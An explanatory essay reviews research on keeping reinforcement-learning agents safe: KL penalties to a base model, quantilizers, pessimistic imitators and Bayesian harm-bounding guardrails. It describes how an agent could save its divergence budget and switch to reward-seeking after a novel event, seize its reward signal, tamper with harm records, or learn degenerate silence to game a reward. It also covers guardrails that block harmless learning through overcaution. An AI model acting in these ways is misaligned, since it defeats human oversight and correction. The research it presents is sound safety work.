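Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the weakness can be extreme if very large errors in the reward are not rare enough. Suppose the base model earns a reward above t with probability 1/t², so it earns over a million once in a trillion outputs. An agent that earns over a million once in 100,000 outputs raises its average reward by at least 10, at a relative entropy from the base model of about 0.00015 nats. Nearly all its outputs are the same as before, so their true quality hardly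 changes. The paper also shows that if extreme errors are at least exponentially rare and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty on relative entropy allows true quality to keep rising.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both seemed to have rewards of this safer kind, though one test was ambiguous. But they doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, and they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect rewards has worked.

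MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a harm requires two steps, and the trusted policy takes each one independently once in 100 times, so it causes the harm once in 10,000 times. A robot that applies a 1% quantilizer to each step separately could take both steps every time. If it applied the quantilizer to the whole plan at once, it would cause the harm at most once in 100 times.

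The trusted policy's record may also depend on information that the agent lacks. If the robot cannot see inside the machines but copies the 90% start rate of the technicians who can, one in ten of the machines it starts will be blocked, although the technicians never start a blocked one. The guarantee then sets no limit, because 100 times a 10% risk is more than 100%.

Carey identifies another condition for the guarantee, a cap on how far an action's true value can exceed its stated reward. Without one, huge hidden benefits in some demonstrations could mask huge hidden harms in others, and only exact imitation has a guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with flawed rewards. One game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, so an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than the ordinary learner in all three games,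 but somewhat worse than plain imitation in two.

### When the trusted policy is only a prediction

So far the agent has had access to the trusted policy itself, but a language model's developers have only a base model that predicts what people would write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the base policy is a Bayesian imitator, which predicts what a trusted policy would do by updating on a record of the policy's past actions.

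There are three policies: the trusted one, the imitator and the trained agent. Learning from demonstrations makes H(trusted, imitator) small, and the penalty keeps H(agent, imitator) small. Developers want H(agent, trusted) to be small, but the first two being small does not guarantee this.

Suppose technicians never disable a machine's safety guard, but an imitator assigns a 1% chance to disabling it. H(trusted, imitator) is only 0.01 nats. An agent that disables the guard 1% of the time matches the imitator exactly, so it receives no penalty. But H(agent, trusted) is infinite, because the technicians never disable the guard and the agent sometimes does.

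Adding demonstrations helps only to a limited extent. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that, for a finite set of states and actions, H(expert, imitator) shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. But if more data cuts the imitator's probability for a behaviour from one in a thousand to one in a million, the penalty for adopting that behaviour only doubles, from 6.9 to 13.8 nats.

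In a new situation, the data may not lower the probability at all. Suppose the site has never had a fire drill. The records fit the hypothesis that technicians always behave as usual no better than the hypothesis that they behave as usual until the first fire drill and then start every machine they see. The second hypothesis is more complicated, so it has a lower prior, but no amount of past data changes the odds between them.

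Suppose the imitator gives the strange hypothesis a credence of 1/1000 when the first drill begins. The agent now follows that hypothesis, which predicts each of the agent's actions with certainty. The imitator's other hypotheses give each of these actions a 1% chance.

| Agent's action | Imitator's credence in the strange hypothesis beforehand | Probability it gives the action | Cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
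| First | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.51 |
| Second | 9.1% | 10.0% | 2.30 |
| Third | 90.9% | 91.0% | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

The imitator updates on the agent's actions as though a technician had taken them, so after three actions it assigns a high probability to the strange behaviour continuing. The total penalty approaches but never exceeds log 1000, or 6.9 nats, however many more actions the agent takes. If λ is 1 and the behaviour yields an extra 0.1 reward per action, the extra reward outweighs the penalty after 70 actions.

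### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can pursue almost any goal while staying close to an imitator of a trusted policy. Their imitator is Solomonoff induction, which has a universal prior like AIXI's and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If an instruction to switch to pursuing the agent's reward after some event E is Δ bits long, adding it to any such program multiplies the program's prior by about 2^(−Δ). If E has never happened before, the original and modified programs have made identical predictions, so the training data doesn't change the ratio between their weights. When E occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), and the agent can adopt it with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

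The addition must describe the event, the reward and a target reward, and include a fixed amount of code for planning. For any target below the highest possible expected reward, some policy beats the target with only this addition. A Δ of 10 bits would give the 6.9 nats in the example. A real Δ would probably be much larger, but even 1,000 bits would average only 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions.

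The theorem assumes that the agent has enough computing power to find such policies and that a program can calculate the agent's reward. The result is most worrying if the reward and the event are both simple to describe. The claim that near-maximal reward is harmful is a separate assumption. Cohen and colleagues have in mind an agent that could get the highest reward by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from intervening.

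Cohen and colleagues prove that training the imitator until simple new events run out would take impossibly long, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, the moment a clock first reaches some large round number is new but easy to describe. The agent can behave exactly like the imitator until such a moment and save its whole budget for afterwards.

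Limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse than limiting relative entropy. This distance adds up the differences between two policies' probabilities, so a limit on it lets the agent move a little probability to an action that the trusted policy never takes. Under such a limit, only actions that maximise reward become more likely, even if the agent has a perfect copy of the trusted policy. A finite limit on relative entropy at least prevents the agent from taking any action to which the base policy gives zero probability.

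### A teacher who says nothing

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral, an open language model, generated the student's lines and also served as the teacher's base policy. The agent's reward was another model's score, from 0 to 1, for how positive the student's replies were. The agent's total divergence from the base policy was limited to 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), instead of being discouraged by a fixed penalty.

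The agents allowed 20 nats of divergence from the base model learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5. These agents used much of their budget in the first few turns, after which silence used little more because the base model had come to predict it. They also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. The agents with 10 nats did the same only some of the time.

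Cohen and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts. It rated the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%. When they doubled the conversation length without raising the total budget, empty replies stayed about as common for the 10-nat agents and became more common for the 20-nat agents. Behaviour can therefore change a lot even when the average penalty per token is low.

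A 10-nat budget is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model gives it a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from the people who wrote the data than from the model that imitates them, as the theory predicts, but they did not measure this.

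The experiment supports only part of the argument. It shows an agent using a modest budget to switch to simple behaviour to which its base model gave some probability. It doesn't show that reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, since silence happened to suit this reward. Mixtral isn't a Bayesian imitator of the kind in the theorem, and no computer can run one exactly. The theorem proves that a suitable policy exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the systems of the time were too weak to exhibit the exact failure.

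They also describe all leading language models as trained with this penalty, which is no longer a safe generalisation. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports dropping the penalty, which it calls common practice, and seeing no over-optimisation as a result. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best penalty strength varies by subject, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. These findings concern performance and stable training, so they don't show that a model trained without the penalty would avoid harmful ways of earning reward.

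Even developers who keep the penalty may not hold the model close to its original base. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model in training. If a behaviour starts at a probability of 0.01% and doubles before each of ten replacements, it ends at about 10%, although the relative entropy never exceeds 0.022 nats at any stage.

Developers also have to estimate the penalty from samples, because they can't sum over every possible output. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that one popular method doesn't optimise the intended objective, and that another has no effect on average, whatever its weight. In the paper's main tests on two models, the method that matched the intended penalty led to better performance, including on subjects outside the training data.

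### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Cohen and colleagues propose a different base policy, a pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. It keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the trusted policy. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. Here is an example with two equally credible hypotheses.

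| Action | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the machine | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Wait | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.10 |
| Disable the guard | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.30 |

The ordinary imitator gives a 2.5% chance of disabling the guard, which a trained agent could amplify. The pessimistic imitator gives that action zero probability, so any finite limit on the agent's divergence from it rules the action out. Adding a strange hypothesis to the pessimistic imitator's set can only lower an action's probability, so it can't create a loophole.

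If the true hypothesis about the trusted policy is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted policy does. It follows that

H(agent, trusted) ≤ H(agent, pessimistic imitator)

so any limit on the right-hand side also holds for the left. Developers can make it as likely as they wish that the set always contains the true hypothesis, by admitting less credible hypotheses, but the agent may then ask for help more often. Over time, the chance that the imitator asks for help falls towards zero.

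This guarantee fails if the imitator's set of hypotheses leaves out the true one, as in other cases of misspecification. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the pessimistic imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards such an approximation, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

The proposal also limits what a very capable agent could achieve. One commenter on the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objects that the plan works only until you want an AI to do something you couldn't do yourself. Another would happily reward an AI for curing malaria, even if it took some steps that the commenter couldn't imagine taking. A pessimistic imitator could ask for help at each of those steps, but the person it asks may not know whether the step is a good idea.

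## Can a Bayesian posterior decide which actions to block?

The pessimistic imitator asks a person for help when its hypotheses disagree about what the trusted policy would do. A guardrail can be similarly cautious without a trusted policy. When an agent proposes an action, a separate system estimates the probability that the action will do harm, and the guardrail blocks it if the estimate is above a fixed limit. Bengio and colleagues (2024) assume that this separate system is a Bayesian oracle, which can compute the posterior of every theory it considers and the probability of harm under each.

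They introduce the problem with a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is true, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the risk, the majority can outvote the member who is right. Using the highest estimate is safer, because it can't be lower than the right member's. But real theories aren't equally plausible, and almost any action ends in disaster under some far-fetched theory. So the guardrail needs a rule for when a theory is too implausible to count.

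### Three theories and one action

Suppose the oracle considers three theories, and an agent proposes an action with these probabilities of harm.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Posterior × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.012 |

The simplest estimate is the average, weighted by the posteriors. It is the sum of the last column, or 1.7%.

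Bengio and colleagues study two more cautious rules. The highest-product rule uses the probability of harm under the theory with the largest number in the last column. Here that theory is C, so the estimate is 60%.

The plausible-set rule ranks the theories by posterior and keeps those that pass a test, which depends on a number α between 0 and 1:

posterior of the theory ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it)

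The rule then uses the highest probability of harm in the set. Theory A always passes. B has 0.08 out of a total of 0.98, or 8.2%, and C has 0.02 out of 1, or 2%.

| Rule | Estimated risk | Decision with a 2% limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.7% | Permit |
| Highest product | 60% | Block |
| Plausible set, α = 0.1 | 0.1% | Permit |
| Plausible set, α = 0.05 | 5% | Block |
| Plausible set, α = 0.01 | 60% | Block |

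The posterior and the limit are the same in every row, but the decision changes. The plausible-set rule isn't always the more cautious one. When α is 0.1, it excludes B and C, while the average still gives them some weight.

Suppose the agent wants to take this action 1,000 times. The average implies about 17 harms, but because the same theory is true every time, the agent faces a 90% chance of about one harm, an 8% chance of about 50, and a 2% chance of about 600. If the oracle can observe the results, the first harm will raise its average estimate from 1.7% to 44%. The guardrail will then block the remaining attempts, which is good protection if the first harm is minor, such as a dented machine, but not if it is a death.

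### The bound for independent data

Bengio and colleagues prove that the highest-product rule eventually works if the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution and the true theory is on the oracle's list with a positive prior. Under these conditions, the true theory at some point gains the highest posterior and never loses it again. After that, the proof is short:

1. The rule picks the theory with the highest product, so that theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's.
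2. Its posterior is no larger than the true theory's.
3. Its probability of harm must therefore be at least as high as the true one.

Each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival, on average, by the relative entropy between them. If a machine jams on 25% of days and the rival theory predicts 10%, the log odds grow by an average of 0.133 bits a day. Starting from even odds, the true theory is then favoured by about 10,000 to 1 after 100 days.

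The proof doesn't show when the true theory has become the most probable one, and the rule can fail before then. Suppose C is true but has a posterior of only 0.001, while B still has 0.08 and A has the rest. B now has the highest product, so the rule estimates the risk at 5% when it is really 60%.

Independence is also a strong assumption for data from a learning agent, because the agent's past observations affect what it does next and therefore what it sees. Developers could get independent data by running a fixed policy many times and sampling from the results at random, but this would exclude the data that the agent gathers as it learns.

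### The bound for dependent data

Without independence, the true theory may never have the highest posterior. But its posterior is unlikely to fall very far, which is enough to justify the plausible-set rule.

The argument concerns 1 divided by the true theory's posterior, a number that rises when the evidence is misleading. Take the robot with its sensor, and suppose that the machine is in fact clear. The robot's credence in this starts at 0.90. A "clear" reading, which has a 95% chance, raises it to 0.977, and a "blocked" reading, which has a 5% chance, lowers it to 0.36. The average of the new value is

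0.95 × (1 / 0.977) + 0.05 × (1 / 0.36) ≈ 1.11 = 1 / 0.90

so on average the number hasn't changed. In general, let w be the true theory's posterior, t(z) the probability of observation z under the true theory, and m(z) its average probability under all the theories. The new posterior is w × t(z) / m(z), so the expected value of its inverse is

Σ t(z) × m(z) / (w × t(z)) = (1/w) Σ m(z) ≤ 1/w

A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits the chance that a positive supermartingale ever reaches k times its starting value to at most 1 in k. If the chance were greater, someone could buy a share whose price behaved this way, sell it once the price reached k times its starting value, and expect a profit even though the price never rises on average.

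The probability that the true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is therefore at most δ. Suppose the machine is clear and the robot starts with 90% credence that it is. The chance that this credence ever drops below 9% is at most one in ten, however many readings the robot takes.

The bound on harm follows. If

α < δ × prior of the true theory

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is in the plausible set at every step. The highest probability of harm in the set is then never below the true one.

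Suppose each theory in the three-theory case had a prior of at least 0.2 and we want the bound to hold with 95% probability. Then α has to be below 0.01, so the set includes C and the guardrail has to use the 60% figure. An α of 0.05 would guarantee the bound with less than 75% probability. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that needs no set: the highest product divided by δ times the true theory's prior. Here that gives 0.012 / 0.01, or 120%, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

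The argument can't be improved much without further assumptions. In one example, the first observation is certain under a false theory but has only a 5% chance under the true one, and every later observation is a fair coin toss under both. If the unlikely observation occurs and the true theory had a low prior, its posterior falls to about a twentieth of that prior and stays there, because later observations don't distinguish the two theories.

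To choose α, developers need a lower limit on the prior of a theory that nobody can identify. If the list of theories is finite, they can use the lowest prior on the list. An infinite list has no lowest prior, so any α they choose will be too high for some theories.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has some of ten possible features, and a hidden pattern determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent knows each arm's features but not the pattern. It starts with equal credence in all 1,024 possible patterns, updates after every pull, and tends to choose arms with higher expected rewards.

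If a reward exceeds the best arm's average, the machine explodes and the agent dies. A run lasts at most 25 pulls and ends early if the guardrail rejects every arm.

The best arm is the most dangerous in this setup because it explodes whenever its reward is above its average, which happens on half of its pulls. An arm explodes on 16% of pulls if its average is 1 lower than the best arm's, 2.3% if it is 2 lower, and 0.13% if it is 3 lower.

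The experiment compared the three rules with a "cheating" guardrail that was given the true pattern, over 10,000 runs and a range of harm limits. The cheating guardrail had no deaths when the limit was low enough, but its death rate was moderately high at 10%. That limit allows arms that explode on 2.3% of pulls, and 25 such pulls carry the same 44% risk as the robot's 25 starts. The averaging guardrail also had no deaths at low limits.

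Under the plausible-set rule, developers can change α to trade reward for fewer deaths, or the reverse. Lowering α can only add patterns to the set, so in any given situation the guardrail blocks everything it blocked before and possibly more. With α at 1, the set contains a single pattern, which at the start is an arbitrary choice among 1,024. For a 95% guarantee, α must be below about 0.00005, and the set then starts with all 1,024 patterns. Any arm with enough features is the best arm under one of these patterns, and under that pattern it has a 50% chance of exploding, so the guardrail rejects all such arms before the agent has pulled any. If all ten arms have enough features, the run ends with no death and no reward.

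The highest-product rule had no guarantee in this test, because each pull depended on the earlier ones and different patterns could predict the same rewards.

### When the truth is missing or the record is wrong

Both bounds hold only if the true theory has a positive prior. If the true theory is left out, the guarantee is lost however small α is. When the robot's list lacked the true jam rate, the robot became almost certain of a false one. Its plausible set would soon have contained only that false theory, and the guardrail would have relied on it.

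The posterior may also never settle. Suppose a coin is fair, but the oracle considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads three quarters of the time and that it does so one quarter of the time. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first theory, and each tail divides them by three. Bengio and colleagues show that the oracle will become almost certain of one theory and then the other, infinitely often. If an action is dangerous only when the coin favours heads, the guardrail will keep switching between blocking and allowing it, even though the coin stays the same.

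A different problem arises when the oracle learns about harm from records. One theory may predict when harm occurs, and another when someone records harm. While the records are accurate, the two theories make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the odds between them. But their predictions differ for an action that disables the recording system and then injures someone.

Suppose the rival theory is simpler and has a posterior of 99%, leaving 1% for the true theory. Under the rival, this action has no chance of recorded harm, while under the true theory it has a 90% chance of real harm. The posterior-weighted average is 0.9%, so a 2% limit permits the action. A plausible set with α below 0.01 includes both theories. The highest risk in the set is 90%, so the same limit blocks the action.

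This protection may work only once. After the first successful tampering, the data come from a false record, so they favour the theory about records over the theory about harm. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering itself as a harm, so that the guardrail can block the first instance.

### Blocking the evidence that would help

A cautious guardrail can prevent an agent from learning that an action is safe. In the three-theory case with α at 0.01, the estimated risk is 60% because C is just plausible enough to be included in the set. A single harmless trial would multiply C's weight by 0.4, which would remove C from the set and cut the estimate to 5%, but the guardrail blocks that trial.

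Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among their open problems. One remedy they suggest is a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe, that can show the agent what is harmless. Cohen and Hutter (2020) had already designed an agent that uses a mentor in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models, without a separate guardrail. Suppose the action in the three-theory case gives a reward of 0.9 if it does no harm and 0 if it does, while an alternative always gives 0.5. If β is 0.95, the agent considers only A and B, and it takes the action because the worst-case expected reward is 0.855. If β is 0.99, the agent also considers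 C, which lowers the worst case to 0.36, so it chooses the alternative.

At each step, the agent can also let its mentor choose. To decide, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn if both were true. It defers if that reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero, which means no option is sure to be worth anything.

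Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor, and that its chance of deferring falls towards zero. It can also do better. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 1/2, the agent ends up choosing the better one more than half the time, whatever the value of β. The results assume that the agent's lists include the true models of the world and of the mentor, and they give no upper bound on how long the learning takes.

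### Respecting precedent

Their main safety result covers any event that has never happened before, provided that the agent's models are complex enough to detect it. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

(1 − β) / w

where w is the prior of a particular false model. This model matches the true world exactly until the event occurs, and then predicts zero reward forever. If w is 0.001 and developers will accept a 1% chance of failure, β has to be 0.99999.

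The proof uses the same supermartingale. Until the event happens, the false model makes the same predictions as the true one, so the ratio of their posteriors stays constant. The true model's posterior probably never falls very far, so the false model's doesn't either, and if β is high enough, the agent always takes the false model into account. The worst-case value of causing the event is then zero, so the agent either does something else or defers.

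Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior contained a similar hypothesis, under which disobedience led to hell, and it kept a robot from ever starting a machine. The mentor makes the idea useful here, because if the mentor starts the machine and rewards continue, the agent learns that the hypothesis was false.

The designers don't have to describe the event, or even think of it, which is useful when nobody can list every possible disaster. But the theorem covers good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent, like the pessimistic imitator, would probably leave the first cure for a disease to a person. And if the mentor causes a disaster once, that kind of disaster is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem no longer covers it.

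Pessimism may also discourage an agent from tampering with its rewards. Suppose the agent has two models that fit its experience equally well. In one, its reward is whatever number someone types at a keyboard, and in the other it is how satisfied the operators are. Seizing the keyboard has a high value under the first model and a low value under the second. An ordinary Bayesian agent might try it to find out which model is right, while a pessimistic agent that considers both would judge it by the lower value. Cohen and Hutter present this argument as informal and advise taking the worry about tampering more seriously than the reassurance that pessimism would discourage it.

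### Where would the oracle come from?

The pessimistic agent is impractical to compute unless its models are very simple, and the same difficulty affects the harm bounds. A co-author who introduced the 2024 paper on the AI Alignment Forum expected readers to object that getting a Bayesian oracle is the hard part. The experiments avoid this problem by using toy settings where the calculations can be exact, as Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*.

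A practical system would have to train a neural network to estimate the posteriors. Its estimates would contain errors, and the agent might learn to propose the actions whose harm the network underestimates. If training gave the network goals of its own, it could also understate the risk of actions that served them.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues address this last worry in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). They propose training a system, the Scientist AI Predictor, to approximate the Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. The Predictor would answer questions such as how likely a person is to come to harm if a chatbot sends a certain reply, but it would not choose the reply.

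The design separates facts from claims before training begins. If a website claims in 2025 that the Earth is flat, the training data record that the website made this claim on that date. "The Earth is flat" is a separate statement, and the Predictor has to infer its probability. The person at the door faced the same choice between conditionalising on "it is my friend" and "it looked like my friend". The separation is also meant to stop the Predictor from imitating people. It should treat a threat in its data as something somebody wrote that needs explaining, rather than as an example of how to talk. Bengio and colleagues specify what this preparation has to achieve but don't give a complete method.

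Training then uses a fixed set of data. Nobody may reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens when people use its answers. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of an answer, including one of its own, by treating the answer as an intervention. "Disinterested" means that its training does not favor answers for their effects.

The paper expresses this as a symmetry. If we swap future events that the prior can't distinguish, such as heads and tails in all later coin tosses, training must treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. For example, suppose a number drifts left or right depending partly on the Predictor's forecasts. A Predictor with this symmetry can't push the number towards 5 from both sides, because from mirrored positions it would have to push just as hard towards −5. It could still push the number towards 0, which is its own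 mirror image, so the symmetry doesn't rule out every kind of steering.

### A test of added harm

The 2026 guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it. It uses log-odds, where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)):

added harm = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold)

A negative result counts as zero. The guardrail withholds the answer if the added harm reaches a set threshold. The same test could apply to an agent's actions, with the agent falling back on a cautious default instead of withholding an answer.

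Log-odds are sensitive to small risks. Raising the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million adds 0.69 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41. A rule that blocks any action adding more than 0.5 would therefore block the first increase and permit the second, although the second adds 100,000 times as much probability of harm. Developers would need to take the background risk into account when choosing the threshold.

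Small additions can also build up. If 50 answers each add 0.1, well below the threshold, and the additions accumulate, the odds of harm are multiplied by 148, and a risk of one in 10,000 becomes 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit for the whole period of use. They acknowledge that passing the test for each answer doesn't guarantee staying within this limit, so developers have to check that separately.

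The comparison is also a safeguard only if the Predictor has learned something about harm. If the Predictor gives every question the same probability, the estimated difference between releasing and withholding is zero, so a guardrail with any positive threshold blocks nothing.

### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above the overall limit, compared with never releasing any answer. The harm must require many coordinated errors, such as a chatbot gradually damaging many users' mental health.

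Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the posterior. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictor's settings are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

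If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. The bound holds because the dangerous fraction within each band is at most C × R, so the average across the bands can't be higher.

Everything then depends on whether R and C are small, and the paper gives arguments for this but no measurements. The case for a small C is that training never rewards harmful consequences, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This could still happen if a rewarded feature happened to correlate with dangerousness.

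The case for a small R is that a dangerous Predictor has to make many specific mistakes. Suppose that harming 100 of the chatbot's users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, and that 1% of the Predictors in a band make any given mistake. If the mistakes were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues say that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

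Independence is the doubtful assumption, because a Predictor that underestimates slow, cumulative harm could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If 1% of the Predictors in a band have this flaw, R is at least 1%, and the theorem gives no protection when C is 1,000. According to the paper's appendix, its estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss.

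Researchers could refute the assumption that R is small by searching a band and finding many dangerous Predictors. A search that found none would be little evidence that R is small, especially among accurate Predictors, because random settings almost never produce them.

### Safe according to the posterior

The theorem uses the posterior to measure danger, and the posterior may differ from the truth. In the three-theory case, a perfect Predictor would give a 1.7% risk of harm, because that is what its prior and data support. If C is true, the real risk is 60%. Bengio and colleagues exclude harms of this kind from their claims, and they leave open whether the data contain enough information to reveal the relevant hazards.

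An advantage of this choice is that the posterior is fixed once the prior and the data are settled, so developers can bring the Predictor closer to it with more computation. They can't bring it closer to the truth this way, because computation can't give the robot more information about the machine than its readings contain.

The 2024 bounds were more ambitious because they limited the true probability of harm, but they held only if the true theory had a positive prior and α was small enough. The 2026 theorem doesn't need the true theory to be among the candidates, because it doesn't bound the true probability. The 2026 guardrail also uses the Predictor's averaged estimate rather than the estimate from the most alarming plausible theory. A developer could combine the two approaches by using the Predictor to estimate harm under each theory, though finding the right theories to use is one of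 the open problems from 2024.

The two papers deal with different failures. A Predictor with no hidden goals can still lack relevant information, and a cautious rule over theories doesn't help if the system supplying the probabilities deliberately misreports them.

### When abstention is dangerous

Blocking an action makes an agent safer only if the default is safer than the action. Suppose the robot's machine is a cooling pump for a chemical tank. Starting it carries a 2.3% risk of an accident, because a blocked pump may burst. If the pump stays off, the tank has a 20% chance of overheating, with equally bad results. A guardrail with a 2% limit on the risk of each action blocks the start, which leaves a risk almost nine times as high.

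Comparing the two options avoids this mistake. Starting lowers the probability of an accident, so the added harm is zero and the 2026 guardrail permits it. But Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the conservative choice, and say the threshold needs separate analysis when it isn't.

A bad default makes other bad options look acceptable. If the default carries a 20% risk, the guardrail permits the robot to vent the tank at a 19% risk of poisoning someone nearby. It does so even if calling an engineer would cut the risk to 0.5%, because it compares the proposed action only with the default.

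An agent's earlier actions can also make abstention dangerous. Suppose a robot starts to lift a heavy load over a walkway. Once the load is in the air, letting go could kill someone, so each further movement easily passes the test. The relevant comparison is between the whole lift and never starting it, so the limit for a whole period of use compares the system with one that never acts.

Caution about theories can make the choice worse. In a variant of the pump example, the oracle has two theories about the tank and the pump.

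| | Posterior | Risk if the robot starts the pump | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.95 | 5% | 40% |
| Theory 2 | 0.05 | 60% | 1% |
| Average | | 7.8% | 38% |
| Highest | | 60% | 40% |

A robot that compares the highest risks leaves the pump off, because 40% is less than 60%. It accepts an average risk of 38%, when turning the pump on would carry an average risk of 7.8%. Guarding against the worst theory is easy to defend when the default is harmless under every theory. Here each option is very dangerous under one theory, and by comparing only the worst cases, the robot ignores how much more probable the first theory is.

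For agents that act, Bengio and colleagues call for a conservative default action or policy to use when a proposal looks riskier. The pump's operators could make "call an engineer" the default instead of "leave it off". The 2% limit would then stop the robot from starting the pump, and the risk to the tank would be only 0.5%, as long as the engineer can get there before the tank overheats.

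## What may an agent do when its evidence fits many probabilities?

In most of the examples so far, the robot has known that 10% of machines are blocked. Suppose instead that nobody has kept records at its site, and that reported rates at similar sites range from 5% to 20%. The robot could still start from 10%, but it has no reason to prefer 10% to 8% or 15%. Many philosophers think an agent in this position should have imprecise credences, meaning a set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

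Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives a stranger example before arguing against this view. Someone approaches you on the street and pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? 54% seems no better than 18% or 91%, and a faster computer wouldn't help you choose. Scarce evidence alone doesn't cause this problem. You have hardly any evidence about whether the number of people born in 1984 was even, but you should clearly be about 50% confident that it was.

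The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set of distributions to a committee. Each member has precise credences, and the committee as a whole represents the agent. Every member conditionalises on new evidence. After one "clear" reading, the member who started with a 5% credence in a blockage drops to 1.1%, and the member who started at 20% drops to 5.0%, so the robot's credence now ranges from 1.1% to 5.0%.

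Updating changes each probability in the range but discards none, even those that predicted badly, so a wide range can take a while to narrow. If the robot's range started at 1% to 99%, it would take five "clear" readings in a row to bring the top below 4%. If it started at 0 to 100%, it would never narrow, because evidence can't change a probability of 0 or 100%. Even without those two endpoints, some starting probabilities would be close enough to them to barely move, however much evidence came in. The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief.

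### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a jam reduces utility by 20 times as much as a successful start increases it. The robot should then start if its credence in a blockage is below 4.8%, but its range of credences now runs from below that limit to above it. Starting has an expected utility of 0.77 at the bottom of the range and −0.05 at the top, while waiting has a utility of 0.

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for such cases, including these:

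- The worst-case rule (also called Γ-maximin) finds the lowest expected utility that each action has under any distribution in the set, and picks the action for which this is highest.
- E-admissibility permits any action that has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution.
- Maximality rules out an action only if some single alternative has a higher expected utility under every distribution.

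| "Clear" readings | Range for a blockage | Worst-case rule | E-admissibility and maximality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% to 20% | Wait | Wait |
| One | 1.1% to 5.0% | Wait | Either |
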